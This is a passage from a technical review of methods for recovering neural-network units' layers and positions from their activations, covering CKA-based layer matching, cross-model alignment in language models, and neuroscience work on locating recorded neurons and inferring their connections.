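Dyer and Griffin's result concerns one small architecture, and the size of the correlation matrix alone makes the method hard to apply to larger networks. Li and colleagues' AlexNet-style networks have 659,272 units in their convolutional and dense layers, counting every place in every feature map. The full correlation matrix would need about 3.5 terabytes, compared with half a gigabyte for LeNet-5. Li and colleagues avoided this by pooling the activations from all the places in each map, which reduced their first layer to a 96×96 matrix. Channels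 can still be compared after pooling, but the information about rows and columns is lost.

Partial recordings would also be harder. Leaving out a unit doesn't change the correlation between two others, but it does affect a map built from many correlations. Suppose the solver records a random fifth of the units in a long row where each unit correlates only with those up to two places away. For 64 per cent of the recorded units, the next recorded unit is too far away to correlate with them. The row therefore breaks into pieces averaging about 1.6 recorded units, and the correlations don't show how to order the pieces. Some correlation between pixels might help, because smoother images could create correlations over longer distances and so bridge the gaps.

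The assignment step also loses information when only a fifth of the units are recorded, because most positions then stay empty and the solver is not given their locations. With a full recording, the solver can use the number of units in each layer and the fact that every position is filled.

Neuroscientists have tried to account for cells they can't observe. *Data-driven inference of hidden nodes in networks* (2019) models the 80 most active neurons in a recording from a salamander's retina. Adding hidden neurons to the model kept improving its fit to the recorded activity, but four gave the best explanation after accounting for the extra complexity. This number is a modelling choice and doesn't show how many cells in the retina went unrecorded.

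Wakhloo and Mizera's timing-based method requires no such model of the missing cells, because it estimates the direct connections between two neurons from those neurons' own activity. They also extend their theory to outside inputs that several cells share, by treating the sources of those inputs as extra members of the network. Neither the method nor the extension helps with a partial record of LeNet, because LeNet's activations have no time course.

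If measurement noise is independent between units and adds a fraction *q* to every unit's variance, it reduces a true correlation *r* to *r*/(1 + *q*). In the three-input row, a *q* of 0.26 lowers the neighbour correlation in layer two from 0.84 to 0.67, the noise-free value for layer one. Noise can therefore make units look too shallow, while blurring the images in that row makes them look too deep.

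The two layers would still differ in their weaker correlations. Layer-two units three places apart would correlate at 0.17 with this noise, while layer-one units at that distance are uncorrelated. A method that uses the whole pattern of correlations could detect the difference with enough images. The task gets harder if some units are noisier than others, because the same true correlation then shrinks by different amounts for different pairs.

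### Learning without known positions

Supervised localisation needs units with known positions to learn from, and for most brain recordings neuroscientists have no equivalent at the level of individual connections. One alternative is to calculate the correlation matrix that the architecture should produce, then search for the ordering of the units that best matches the observed matrix to it. This is a quadratic assignment problem, in which how well a unit fits a position depends on where all the others are placed. No known method solves large problems of this type exactly in a reasonable time. The predicted matrix would also depend on the weights and the images, neither of which is available to the solver.

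A second trained network could replace some of the labels. If the solver knew the positions of that network's units, it could run the same images through both networks and pair each unknown unit with the known unit whose activations correlate most strongly with its own. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this would work well for some channels and badly for others, but they don't show how often a unit's best match across another entire network would be in the wrong layer.

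## Recovering depth in larger networks

For networks much larger than LeNet, researchers have mostly studied the easier problem of working out which layer a whole group of units belongs to. They already know which units belong together. They usually also have a second network with labelled layers and have run both networks on the same inputs.

This problem would be trivial in LeNet-5 because no two layers have the same number of units, so a group of 1,176 units has to be S2. Counting units doesn't identify the layer in networks that repeat layers of the same size, such as transformers.

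### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing layers with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Put one layer's activations in a table *X*, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and subtract each unit's mean from its column. Do the same for a second layer to get *Y*, with the same images in the same order. Then

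$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where the double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Apart from a constant factor, *Y*<sup>⊤</sup>*X* contains the covariance of every unit in one layer with every unit in the other. The numerator adds up the squares of these covariances, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

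Shuffling the units within a layer doesn't change any of these sums, so CKA can compare layers whose units are in an unknown order, but it can't locate a unit within its layer.

We can also calculate CKA by comparing images. The table *XX*<sup>⊤</sup> has a row and a column for each image, and an entry is large if the layer responds strongly and similarly to both images. Multiplying each entry of *XX*<sup>⊤</sup> by the matching entry of *YY*<sup>⊤</sup> and adding the products gives the same numerator as before, so two layers have a high CKA if they treat the same pairs of images as similar.

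The image-by-image table *XX*<sup>⊤</sup> and the unit-by-unit table *X*<sup>⊤</sup>*X*, which is the covariance matrix times the number of images, have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If *u* is an eigenvector of the first with eigenvalue λ, then

$$X^{\top}X\,(X^{\top}u)=X^{\top}(XX^{\top}u)=\lambda\,X^{\top}u,$$

so *X*<sup>⊤</sup>*u* is an eigenvector of the second with the same eigenvalue, provided that λ is not zero. For example, suppose one unit outputs 1, 0 and −1 on three images and another outputs 1, −2 and 1. The unit table has 2 and 6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 2 and 6. The image table is

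| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Image 2 | −2 | 4 | −2 |
| Image 3 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

and its eigenvalues are 6, 2 and 0. Both tables describe the same activations, but the image table no longer shows which unit is which. Replacing the two units with rotated mixtures of them would leave it unchanged.

CKA gives most weight to the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. The two-unit layer has a CKA of 0.95 with a layer containing only its second unit and 0.32 with a layer containing only its first, because the second unit has three times the variance of the first. Localisation from Pearson correlations ignores such differences in variance.

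### Matching layers between trained networks

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer architecture. They trained each from different starting weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For every layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted the match as correct if both layers had the same position in the architecture. They left out the output layer, so guessing would have been right about 11 per cent of the time.

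| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| CKA based on distances between images | 80.6–99.3% |

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted combinations of two layers' units that correlate most strongly. SVCCA first discards patterns with little variance, and PWCCA gives more weight to the combinations that account for more of a layer's activity. Linear regression measures how well one layer's activations predict the other's. Linear HSIC is CKA without the scaling, so the scaling alone raised the accuracy from 22.2 to 99.3 per cent.

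One problem with CCA is that it gives a pattern with tiny variance as much weight as one that dominates the layer. Kornblith and colleagues also proved that any measure that ignores variance in this way gives the same result for all layers with at least as many units as images, if the activations on different images are linearly independent. With 1,000 images, such a measure couldn't distinguish C1, S2 and C3 in LeNet-5.

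CKA's advantage was much smaller in transformers. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten of them to translate English into German and compared their 12 sublayers on 3,000 sentences. Linear CKA matched 74 to 96 per cent of sublayers correctly and CCA with squared correlations matched 88 to 95 per cent, depending on where in the sublayer they recorded the activations. The near-perfect score in the first test therefore depended as much on the small convolutional networks as on CKA.

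Matching also becomes ambiguous if several layers do almost the same thing. Kornblith and colleagues made a convolutional network eight times deeper by repeating its layers, and used CKA to find that more than half of the network was very similar to the last layer. When they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which suggests that the later layers were redundant. Activations alone may not be enough to put such layers in order.

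A solver might manage without a second network if similarity falls steadily with the distance between layers. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, included this among six tests of 24 similarity measures. They calculated the rank correlation between similarity and closeness, which is 1 if nearer layers are always more similar. Results for three of the networks were:

| Measure | GraphSAGE (graphs) | BERT (text) | ResNet18 (images) |
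|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Linear CKA | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Distance correlation | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| One-to-one matching of units | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

No measure was best across all the tests and types of data. Even a perfect score here would only let a solver arrange the layers in a line. The solver would need another clue, such as the size of the output layer, to tell which end comes first.

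### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two networks can have similar image tables simply because some of the images look alike. This is the same problem as the confounding correlations in the LeNet work, but at the level of whole layers.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed how serious this can be in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They took ResNet-18, an image classifier, and effectively randomised it twice by adding large random numbers to its weights. On 20 photographs, the first layers of the two randomised networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original network and a version trained further on CIFAR-10.

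Their remedy is to compare the raw pixels of every pair of images in the same way, which gives an input table *K*<sub>0</sub>. If *K* is a layer's image table, they calculate

$$K' = K-\alpha K_0,$$

choosing the number α that makes the entries of *K*′ as small as possible overall. They then remove any negative eigenvalues, since CKA requires tables without them, and compute CKA from what remains. This reduced the score of the randomised pair from 0.99 to 0.43 and that of the related pair from 0.95 to 0.72, which put the two pairs in the expected order.

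Deconfounded CKA still matched layers across five ResNet-18 networks trained from different starting weights. On average, each layer was most similar to its counterpart in the other networks, as with ordinary CKA.

A harder test compared one network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Cui and colleagues counted how many of the 50 pairs each measure found significantly more similar than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, deconfounded CKA detected this similarity in every pair, while ordinary CKA detected it in none or 28 per cent, depending on how they made the random networks. From the fifth block on, deconfounded CKA detected it in at most 4 per cent of pairs and ordinary CKA in none. The two kinds of network may differ more in their later layers because they learned different classes. Cui and colleagues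 also suggest that subtracting a multiple of the input table may be too crude for deep layers.

The localisation solver couldn't use this correction because it has no access to the images. The correction may not always help, either, because if similarity inherited from the inputs fades with depth, the amount that remains is a clue to the layer. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a decline in language models. At the first layer, scrambled text produced almost as much similarity between models as intact sentences did, but the similarity for scrambled text fell in later layers.

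### Language models with different architectures

Layers at similar relative depths also resemble each other in language models of different sizes and designs. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The models had 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers, and all except Falcon Mamba were transformers. Some were closely related, such as Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version.

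Wolfram and Schein gave every model the same 2,048 texts, mostly news articles from the web, and recorded each layer's activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word). For each text *x*, they found the ten other texts with the most similar activations in that layer. If *N<sub>f</sub>*(*x*) is this set of neighbours in layer *f* of one model and *N<sub>g</sub>*(*x*) is the set in layer *g* of another, the similarity of the two layers is

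$$s(f,g)=\frac{1}{10\times 2048}\sum_{x}\left|N_f(x)\cap N_g(x)\right|,$$

the average share of neighbours that the two layers have in common. Choosing neighbours at random would give about 0.5 per cent.

For example, for one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of ten neighbours, many of which ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model shared six neighbours, with no obvious feature connecting them. But layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model shared none, so the agreement between the models didn't come from a few texts that resemble each other at every depth.

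Wolfram and Schein compared every layer of each model with every layer of the others. The most similar layers were at roughly proportional depths, and middle layers matched about as well as early and late ones. The correspondence was looser between models of very different sizes. The early layers of the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B matched those of the 32-layer Mistral 7B almost one to one, while many of Llama's middle layers corresponded to only a few of Mistral's. The late layers all resembled one another, which would make them hard to tell apart.

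To test this pattern, Wolfram and Schein compared the average similarity inside a diagonal band, where the two layers have similar relative depths, with the average outside it. The average was higher inside the band for all 276 pairs of models. They also cut each table of similarities into small blocks and reassembled them at random 100,000 times, which preserves similarities between adjacent layers but destroys the diagonal. The difference was statistically significant for every pair, with *p*-values of at most 0.005 for blocks of 5×5 layers and 0.015 for blocks of 10×10.

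However, the band is wide when one model is much deeper than the other. For a 32-layer and an 80-layer model, it matches each layer of the smaller model with 49 layers of the larger. The test therefore shows a broad correspondence in depth but, unlike Kornblith and colleagues' test, doesn't measure how often a solver would pick the right layer.

The choice of inputs also matters. When Wolfram and Schein used strings of 100 random characters, the models still had many neighbours in common, but the diagonal disappeared. Early and late layers both grouped strings by their last few characters, so a solver could easily have matched an early layer to a late one. A weak diagonal remained when one model received English book passages and the other their German translations. The two networks therefore don't need the same inputs, as long as the solver is told which inputs correspond.

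Results from other methods are mixed. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) matches all the layers of two language models at once and allows one layer to correspond to several. Early layers again matched early layers, and single layers of a shallow model matched several consecutive layers of a deeper one.

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) reduced each layer's activations to two dimensions and found that the middle layers of four transformers looked different from one another. It concludes that matching layers by number is not meaningful. These results don't necessarily conflict with Wolfram and Schein's. Two dimensions captured at least 98 per cent of the variance in those middle layers, but a text's nearest neighbours can depend on the remaining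 variance. Wolfram and Schein also matched layers by relative depth, not by number.

### Identifying the architecture itself

A localisation solver is given the architecture, but neuroscientists often use similarity scores to judge which artificial architecture best resembles the brain. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested this practice by replacing the brain with an artificial network whose architecture they knew.

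Han and colleagues used six image classifiers: three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), one network with feedback loops (CORnet-S), a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which applies dense layers to patches of the image. They used each in turn as the target and compared two kinds of candidate model for it: a second network with the same architecture but different starting weights, and networks with the other five architectures. The Mixer was an exception because its counterpart had identical weights. They showed all the networks 3,200 images of synthetic objects and sampled 3,000 units from each target layer, since brain recordings also cover only some of the cells.

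With linear regression, the correct architecture usually scored highest, but a wrong one did for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For some layers of ResNet18, CORnet-S scored highest. Because CORnet-S is recurrent, a researcher who didn't know the target would have wrongly concluded that it had feedback loops.

CKA gave the correct architecture the highest score for the targets tested, but some incorrect architectures scored nearly as high. The margin grew when Han and colleagues used every unit in each target layer instead of 3,000.

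Images of objects and everyday scenes distinguished the architectures better than images of texture and noise. This may be partly because there were only 135 texture and noise images, compared with at least 3,000 of each other kind. Photographs collected from the web worked at least as well as the ImageNet photographs used for training. These results are another reason to be cautious about using white noise in localisation.

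The scores were less reliable for identifying the general type of architecture. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three targets, none of which had an exact copy among the candidates. CKA showed no significant difference between the two types in 15 of the targets' 54 layers, and regression showed none in 10. Unlike convolution, a transformer's attention mechanism can combine information from anywhere in the image, but a single score for a whole layer doesn't always reveal even this large difference in wiring.

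### Reordering a network from its weights

With the weights, a solver can restore the order of a network's layers exactly. Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, solved a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, which had taken apart a residual network with 48 blocks. Each block has two weight tables. The first turns 48 input values into 96 hidden activations, and the second turns those back into 48 values, which the block adds to its input:

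$$\text{output}=x+W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}x+b_{\text{in}})+b_{\text{out}}.$$

The solver received all the weight tables and biases in random order, along with 10,000 inputs and the original network's prediction for each. There were about 10<sup>122</sup> possible arrangements.

Park first paired the tables. For every combination of a *W*<sub>out</sub> and a *W*<sub>in</sub>, he multiplied them to get a 48×48 table *M* and calculated

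$$d=\frac{|\operatorname{tr}(M)|}{\lVert M\rVert_F},$$

where tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal entries. Correct pairs scored between 1.76 and 3.28, and incorrect pairs never scored above 0.58, so he recovered all 48 pairs.

The diagonal of *M* stands out because of how trained blocks change the signal. Adding a change in an unrelated direction usually makes the signal larger, and 48 such additions could make it grow out of control. To keep the signal's size roughly constant, a block has to add a change that points partly against its input, which makes the diagonal negative on average. Tables from different blocks have no such relationship, so their diagonal entries tend to cancel.

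The next step was to put the blocks in order. Each block changes its input only slightly, so swapping two of them has little effect on the output, and a rough order already gives fairly good predictions. Park tried three starting orders, then repeatedly went through the network and swapped adjacent blocks whenever this reduced the prediction error.

| Starting order | Initial error | Rounds of swaps | Total swaps |
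|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each block's change to the raw inputs | 0.037 | 13 | 122 |
| Size of the weights in *W*<sub>out</sub> | 0.076 | 6 | 72 |
| Ranking based on trial swaps of all 1,128 pairs | 0.003 | 5 | 37 |

The error fell to zero each time. The worst initial order needed fewer swaps than the order based on changes to the inputs, and Park does not establish why.

Access to the weights made it possible to run the network in any order and check the result against its original predictions. A localisation solver has no comparable way to check whether an assignment is correct. The puzzle was also easier because the units within each table were still in their original order. If someone had shuffled the 96 hidden units separately in the two tables, the multiplication would have combined the wrong weights and the diagonal would have lost its distinctive pattern.

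It might be possible to order the blocks without the weights. A solver that had the activations between blocks could look for a chain in which each set of activations differs only slightly from the one before. Park's data contained only the inputs and the final predictions, not these activations.

### Single units

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have located single units in a transformer from their activations. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) pairs units in independently trained transformers by correlation, but only to find units with similar responses. Because of the 1/*n* limit, a method for locating hidden units in a transformer's dense layers could at best identify each unit's layer.

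*Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons* (2026) comes closest in method, although it concerns the visual cortex of mice. It describes a transformer trained to predict, from the correlation matrix of 512 neurons, what each one responds to. The transformer's predictions of preferred orientation were off by 25° on average, compared with 41° for the best constant guess, and its predictions of receptive field location explained 23 per cent of the variation. Preferred orientation and receptive field location are properties of a neuron's responses, not its place in the wiring.

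In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) used weights to identify shuffled output units in small artificial networks that classified handwritten digits. Each network had two hidden layers of 50 units. Lässig calculated the cosine similarity between the incoming weights of every two output units, then averaged these similarities over five networks with known output order. For each of ten test networks, he tried all 3,628,800 orderings of the ten output units and chose the one that best fitted the average.

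This method identified 38 per cent of the output units in ordinary networks, compared with 10 per cent by chance. In networks trained with dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training, it identified all of them. The two kinds of network classified digits about equally well, so a method that works on one network may not work on another with the same architecture and similar accuracy.

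Lässig also trained a program to predict how far each shuffled input unit was from the centre of the image, using the similarities between the input units' outgoing weights. It explained 84 per cent of the variation in this distance in ordinary networks and 70 per cent in those with dropout. Some of this success may come from the blank borders of the digit images. Standard training changes an input's weights in proportion to the input's value, so the weights of a pixel that is always zero stay at their random starting values. Distance from the centre gives only part of a unit's position, because it doesn't distinguish left from right or top from bottom.

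## Locating recorded neurons in the brain

Neuroscientists can predict roughly where in the brain a recorded neuron sits, but their methods choose among a handful of regions or layers, not thousands of exact positions. Tolossa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons throughout the brain embed robust signatures of their anatomical location*, did this from each neuron's own spike timing. Their results show that activity reflects location in brains too, but they don't test the approach that worked on LeNet, which uses correlations between neurons. Methods that combine the activity of many neurons are closer to that approach.

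### Spike timing in single neurons

The recordings come from the Allen Institute, which inserted thin silicon probes lined with electrodes into the brains of awake mice. The mice watched moving stripes, a clip from the film *Touch of Evil* or a blank grey screen. For their main tests, Tolossa and colleagues used 18,691 neurons from 32 mice. They kept only the time of each spike, because they wanted to know whether timing alone was enough to locate the neurons. They left out the shape of the electrical pulse, which would probably have helped.

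They described each neuron in three ways: by 14 standard statistics, such as its average firing rate; by a histogram of the intervals between its spikes, up to three seconds; and by its average response to each of 40 stripe patterns. A simple linear classifier using the 14 statistics identified the correct large region 53 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. A small neural network using the intervals reached 65 per cent. These figures are balanced accuracies, which average the success rate over the regions, so a classifier can't score well by always naming the most common region.

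Tolossa and colleagues divided the data in two ways. They first pooled the neurons from all the mice and tested the classifier on neurons it hadn't seen, whose neighbours might have been in the training data. They then held back entire mice, so the classifier had to rely on patterns that different animals share. The results for the interval histograms were:

| Task | Options | Chance | Pooled mice | New mice | New mice, averaging over neighbours |
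|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large regions | 4 | 25% | 65% | 65% | 89% |
| Hippocampal areas | 5 | 20% | 42% | 36% | 51% |
| Thalamic areas | 7 | 14% | 39% | 33% | 53% |
| Visual areas of the cortex | 6 | 17% | 26% | 26% | 38% |
| Layers of the visual cortex | 4 | 25% | 47% | 46% | 63% |

The large regions were the hippocampus, thalamus, midbrain and visual cortex. Accuracy in new mice was not significantly lower than in pooled mice for any of these tasks. With pooled mice, the responses to stripes were better than intervals for telling visual areas apart (38 per cent), but accuracy fell in new mice, and for hippocampal areas it was no better than chance.

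Tolossa and colleagues got the figures in the last column by averaging the predictions for neurons on nearby electrodes, which corrected isolated mistakes. The figures therefore don't measure how well the classifier can locate a single neuron. A LeNet solver can't average this way because the units are shuffled, so it has no information about which ones are close together.

They also tested classifiers trained on the Allen recordings with data from ten mice in another laboratory. These mice had been making decisions about what they saw instead of watching passively. Accuracy for large regions was about 80 per cent. Among smaller areas, training on the film and the grey screen as well as the stripes raised accuracy from 40 to 70 per cent for hippocampal areas and from 22 to 58 per cent for thalamic areas, with chance at 25 per cent. Visual areas stayed at 28 per cent, with chance at 20. Varied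 stimuli helped, as varied image sets did in LeNet.

LeNet's units don't spike, so the closest equivalent of the interval histogram would be the distribution of a single unit's activations, including how often a ReLU unit outputs zero. Pearson correlations discard most of that information. The two studies therefore use largely separate kinds of evidence, and a method could combine them.

### A possible by-product

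The journal eLife published the paper with its reviews. One reviewer's main objection was that the differences in spike timing might be a by-product that the brain doesn't use. A neuron's location is fixed, and the type of synapse or the chemicals released there could convey it to the receiving neurons without the spikes having to carry that information.

Tolossa and colleagues replied that, even with the same chemicals, location-specific timing might affect how the receiving neuron processes its input. They proposed changing a neuron's location-specific pattern while disturbing everything else as little as possible, then checking whether perception or behaviour changes. They acknowledged this would be very difficult.

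A second reviewer called the predictions modest and doubted that anyone had expected location to have no effect on activity. The researchers replied that regions with different functions could still follow the same rules of spiking and differ only in the inputs they receive.

The by-product objection matters much less if the aim is only to locate neurons. Prediction requires a stable relationship between activity and location, whether or not the brain uses it. In LeNet, the positional information is certainly a by-product, since no unit has access to the correlation matrix.

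Accuracy is a bigger obstacle. The first reviewer pointed out that the results for smaller areas were too weak for practical use, and Tolossa and colleagues agreed that their model can't replace histology, the examination of brain tissue under a microscope. In *Neurons' spikes may convey their whereabouts*, an article in The Transmitter about an earlier version of the study, the instrument developer Tim Harris says that getting an electrode into the right region is relatively easy and that the real uncertainty is about cortical layers. In the final version, the classifier's accuracy for layers averaged 63 per cent, but it recognised only 28 per cent of neurons in layer 4.

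### Identifying neurons from population activity

In *Know Thyself by Knowing Others*, Arora, Lachi and colleagues (2025) tested whether the activity of other neurons helps predict a neuron's region. Their program, NuCLR, takes a recording of many neurons, in any order, and produces a list of numbers for each one. It is trained without labels to give each neuron similar lists in two stretches of the same recording, and to give different neurons different lists. A linear classifier then learns to predict a neuron's region from its list, much as the LeNet method predicts a unit's position from its eigenvector features.

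Arora and colleagues tested NuCLR on International Brain Laboratory recordings from ten brain regions. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of a region's neurons and is usually right when it names that region. A perfect score is 1. NuCLR averaged 0.53 across the regions in new recording sessions. When they changed NuCLR to process each neuron separately instead of comparing neurons with each other, the average fell to 0.36. The same change reduced the score for distinguishing three types of inhibitory neuron from 0.72 to 0.55.

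These comparisons are the best evidence that a neuron's relationship to others helps to identify it. They don't show that pairwise correlations would be enough, because NuCLR can use any relationship between the neurons' activity. But in another dataset, a method that used only each neuron's own spike intervals was better than NuCLR at separating excitatory from inhibitory neurons in new animals, scoring 0.75 to NuCLR's 0.67.

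Scores were higher when the classifier had labels for some neurons in the same recordings. On the ten-region task, these labels raised NuCLR's score from 0.53 to 0.67. On a smaller dataset with four regions, the score was 0.96 with such labels and 0.58 in new mice. A LeNet solver has a similar advantage if it is given the positions of some units in the network it is tested on.

When Arora and colleagues let an early version of their method compare neurons across several probes, it grouped the neurons by probe instead of by region or cell type. They solved this by treating each probe as a separate population.

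*BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods, again with ten regions, on 13 mice whose region labels none of the methods had trained on. The table shows F1 scores for predictions from a small neural network, with and without information from neighbouring neurons on the same probe.

| Method | Information used | Single neurons | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
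| Interval statistics | The neuron's own spike timing | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| NEMO | Its spike timing and pulse shape | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| NuCLR | Activity of the recorded population | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| NDT-Stitch | Population activity, with training to fill in missing stretches | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Adding neighbours helped NuCLR very little, probably because it had already used their activity. NDT-Stitch also learns from whole populations but did much worse than the interval statistics. So access to other neurons' activity is not enough if a method is trained to do something other than tell neurons apart.

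There is some evidence that neurons' learned descriptions reflect position on a finer scale than regions. *Leveraging unlabelled data for generalizable neural population decoding* (2026) compared 1.23 million pairs of neurons, each pair recorded on the same probe, and found that neurons closer together tended to have more similar descriptions. The relationship was weak, with a rank correlation between similarity and distance of −0.25 to −0.29.

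### The common-input problem

Inferring which neurons connect to each other is harder than identifying their regions. As in LeNet, shared input can make two unconnected neurons, A and B, correlate. If the experimenter didn't record neuron C, which supplies this input, the correlation can look exactly like one caused by a connection between A and B. Recording for longer doesn't help, because it only measures the misleading correlation more precisely.

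*A shotgun sampling solution for the common input problem* (Soudry, Keshri and colleagues, 2013) proposed recording a different random group of neurons at each moment, so that no neuron stays hidden throughout the experiment. The researchers tested this on a simulated network of 50 neurons, 16 of which had no connections to one another but received shared inputs from the other 34. When they recorded only those 16, their method inferred many connections that didn't exist, even with five million time steps, but it recovered the connections well when they recorded a random 16 of the 50 at each step.

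The disadvantage is the recording time, which has to grow roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{N}{p^2},$$

where *N* is the number of neurons and *p* is the fraction recorded at each moment. Recording a tenth of the neurons at a time therefore takes about 100 times as long as recording all of them. Each neuron provides fewer measurements, and the inputs from unrecorded neurons act as additional noise.

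Soudry and colleagues tested the approach only in simulations. They expect it to work with optical imaging, where a microscope can switch quickly between neurons, but not with electrodes, because repeatedly reinserting them would damage the brain. The approach also can't correct for inputs from neurons that the microscope never reaches.

LeNet always responds the same way to the same image, so an experimenter could show the images repeatedly, record a different group of units each time and assemble the complete table of activations. In a brain, measuring how two neurons vary together requires recording both at once, because responses to the same image vary from one showing to the next.

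### The First Connectomics Challenge

*First Connectomics Challenge* (2015) describes a competition to infer the connections among 1,000 simulated neurons. The data imitated calcium imaging, in which neurons glow more brightly after they fire. The organisers also provided networks with known connections so that the 143 entrants could train supervised methods.

The organisers scored entries by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connected pair above a randomly chosen unconnected one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Plain correlation scored 0.87, and the winning team, which relied mainly on careful filtering and partial correlation, scored 0.942. Two supervised methods took third and fourth place, both scoring 0.939. The third-placed method trained decision trees on features derived from correlations, and the fourth trained a convolutional network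 on pairs of signals. The second-placed team did not reveal its code, according to the organisers' Neural Connectomics Challenge page.

*Simple connectome inference from partial correlation statistics in calcium imaging* (2014) describes the winning method. A partial correlation measures how closely two neurons' activity is related after accounting for all the other recorded neurons. If neurons A and B each add independent noise to the signal from neuron C, and the noise has the same variance as the signal, A and B correlate at 0.5, but their partial correlation given C is zero.

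This only works if C is in the recording. The competitors had signals from all 1,000 neurons, so they didn't face the hardest form of the common-input problem. Partial correlation would also be hard to use on LeNet-5, because it normally requires inverting the correlation matrix, which is impossible with only 3,000 images.

An AUC of 0.94 can also be misleading, because the measure can overstate performance when connections are rare (Magrans de Abril, Yoshimoto and Doya, 2017, *Connectivity Inference from Neural Recording Data*). Suppose one in every 100 ordered pairs among 1,000 neurons is connected. A method that finds 80 per cent of the connections, and wrongly reports a connection for 5 per cent of the unconnected pairs, would produce about 8,000 correct connections and 49,000 false ones.

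### What would break the LeNet method

The assignment step has no equivalent in a mouse brain, because there is no fixed list of positions to fill. Each recording captures a different set of neurons, and Han, You and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neuronal Identity as an Organizational Basis for Analyzing Neural Population Dynamics* that the neurons recorded in one animal may have no counterparts among those recorded in another. A solver could predict a neuron's region, layer or type, but it couldn't use the rule that exactly one unit belongs in each position.

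Unrecorded neurons would also be a problem. A probe records hundreds of neurons at once, a tiny fraction of those in a mouse's brain. A map built from eigenvectors would therefore probably break into pieces, as it would for a sparsely recorded row of units, and a better classifier wouldn't restore the missing links.

Time delays would also make the correlation matrix misleading, although this is easier to fix. If B copies a random signal from A one time step later, their correlation at the same moment is zero. Shifting B's signal back by one step raises it to 1. A solver could calculate correlations at several delays if the recording is fast enough. Magrans de Abril and colleagues describe imaging that captured about 100,000 neurons, or 80 per cent of a zebrafish's brain, but only 0.8 times per second. At that speed, direct and indirect effects are hard to tell apart.

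Feedback loops would invalidate rules learned from LeNet, where signals travel in only one direction. Suppose two linear neurons receive independent inputs of equal variance, and one passes half its activity to the other. Their activities then correlate at 0.45. If each passes half its activity to the other, the correlation rises to 0.80 once their activity settles. A classifier could learn to account for feedback loops if its training examples came from networks with similar loops. But a brain has no simple sequence of layers from input to output, so depth would be less useful to predict.

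Longer recordings could offset some effects of noise. Drift is a harder problem, because the activity attributed to one neuron may change during the session. Andre and colleagues had trouble using early data to predict neurons' activity late in a session. They suggest that the identity of recorded neurons may become unreliable over long periods. A correlation matrix for the whole session would then mix different neurons in the same row, and longer recording could make this worse.

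Finally, labelled examples are easy to produce for LeNet but not for brains, where identifying a neuron's region usually requires histology and expert judgement. This is expensive and can't be done in a living animal, and experts sometimes disagree. It might still be possible to predict regions from few labels, since NuCLR scored 0.50 on the ten-region task with an eighth of the labels. Labels for a neuron's exact connections are much scarcer, even in the MICrONS dataset.
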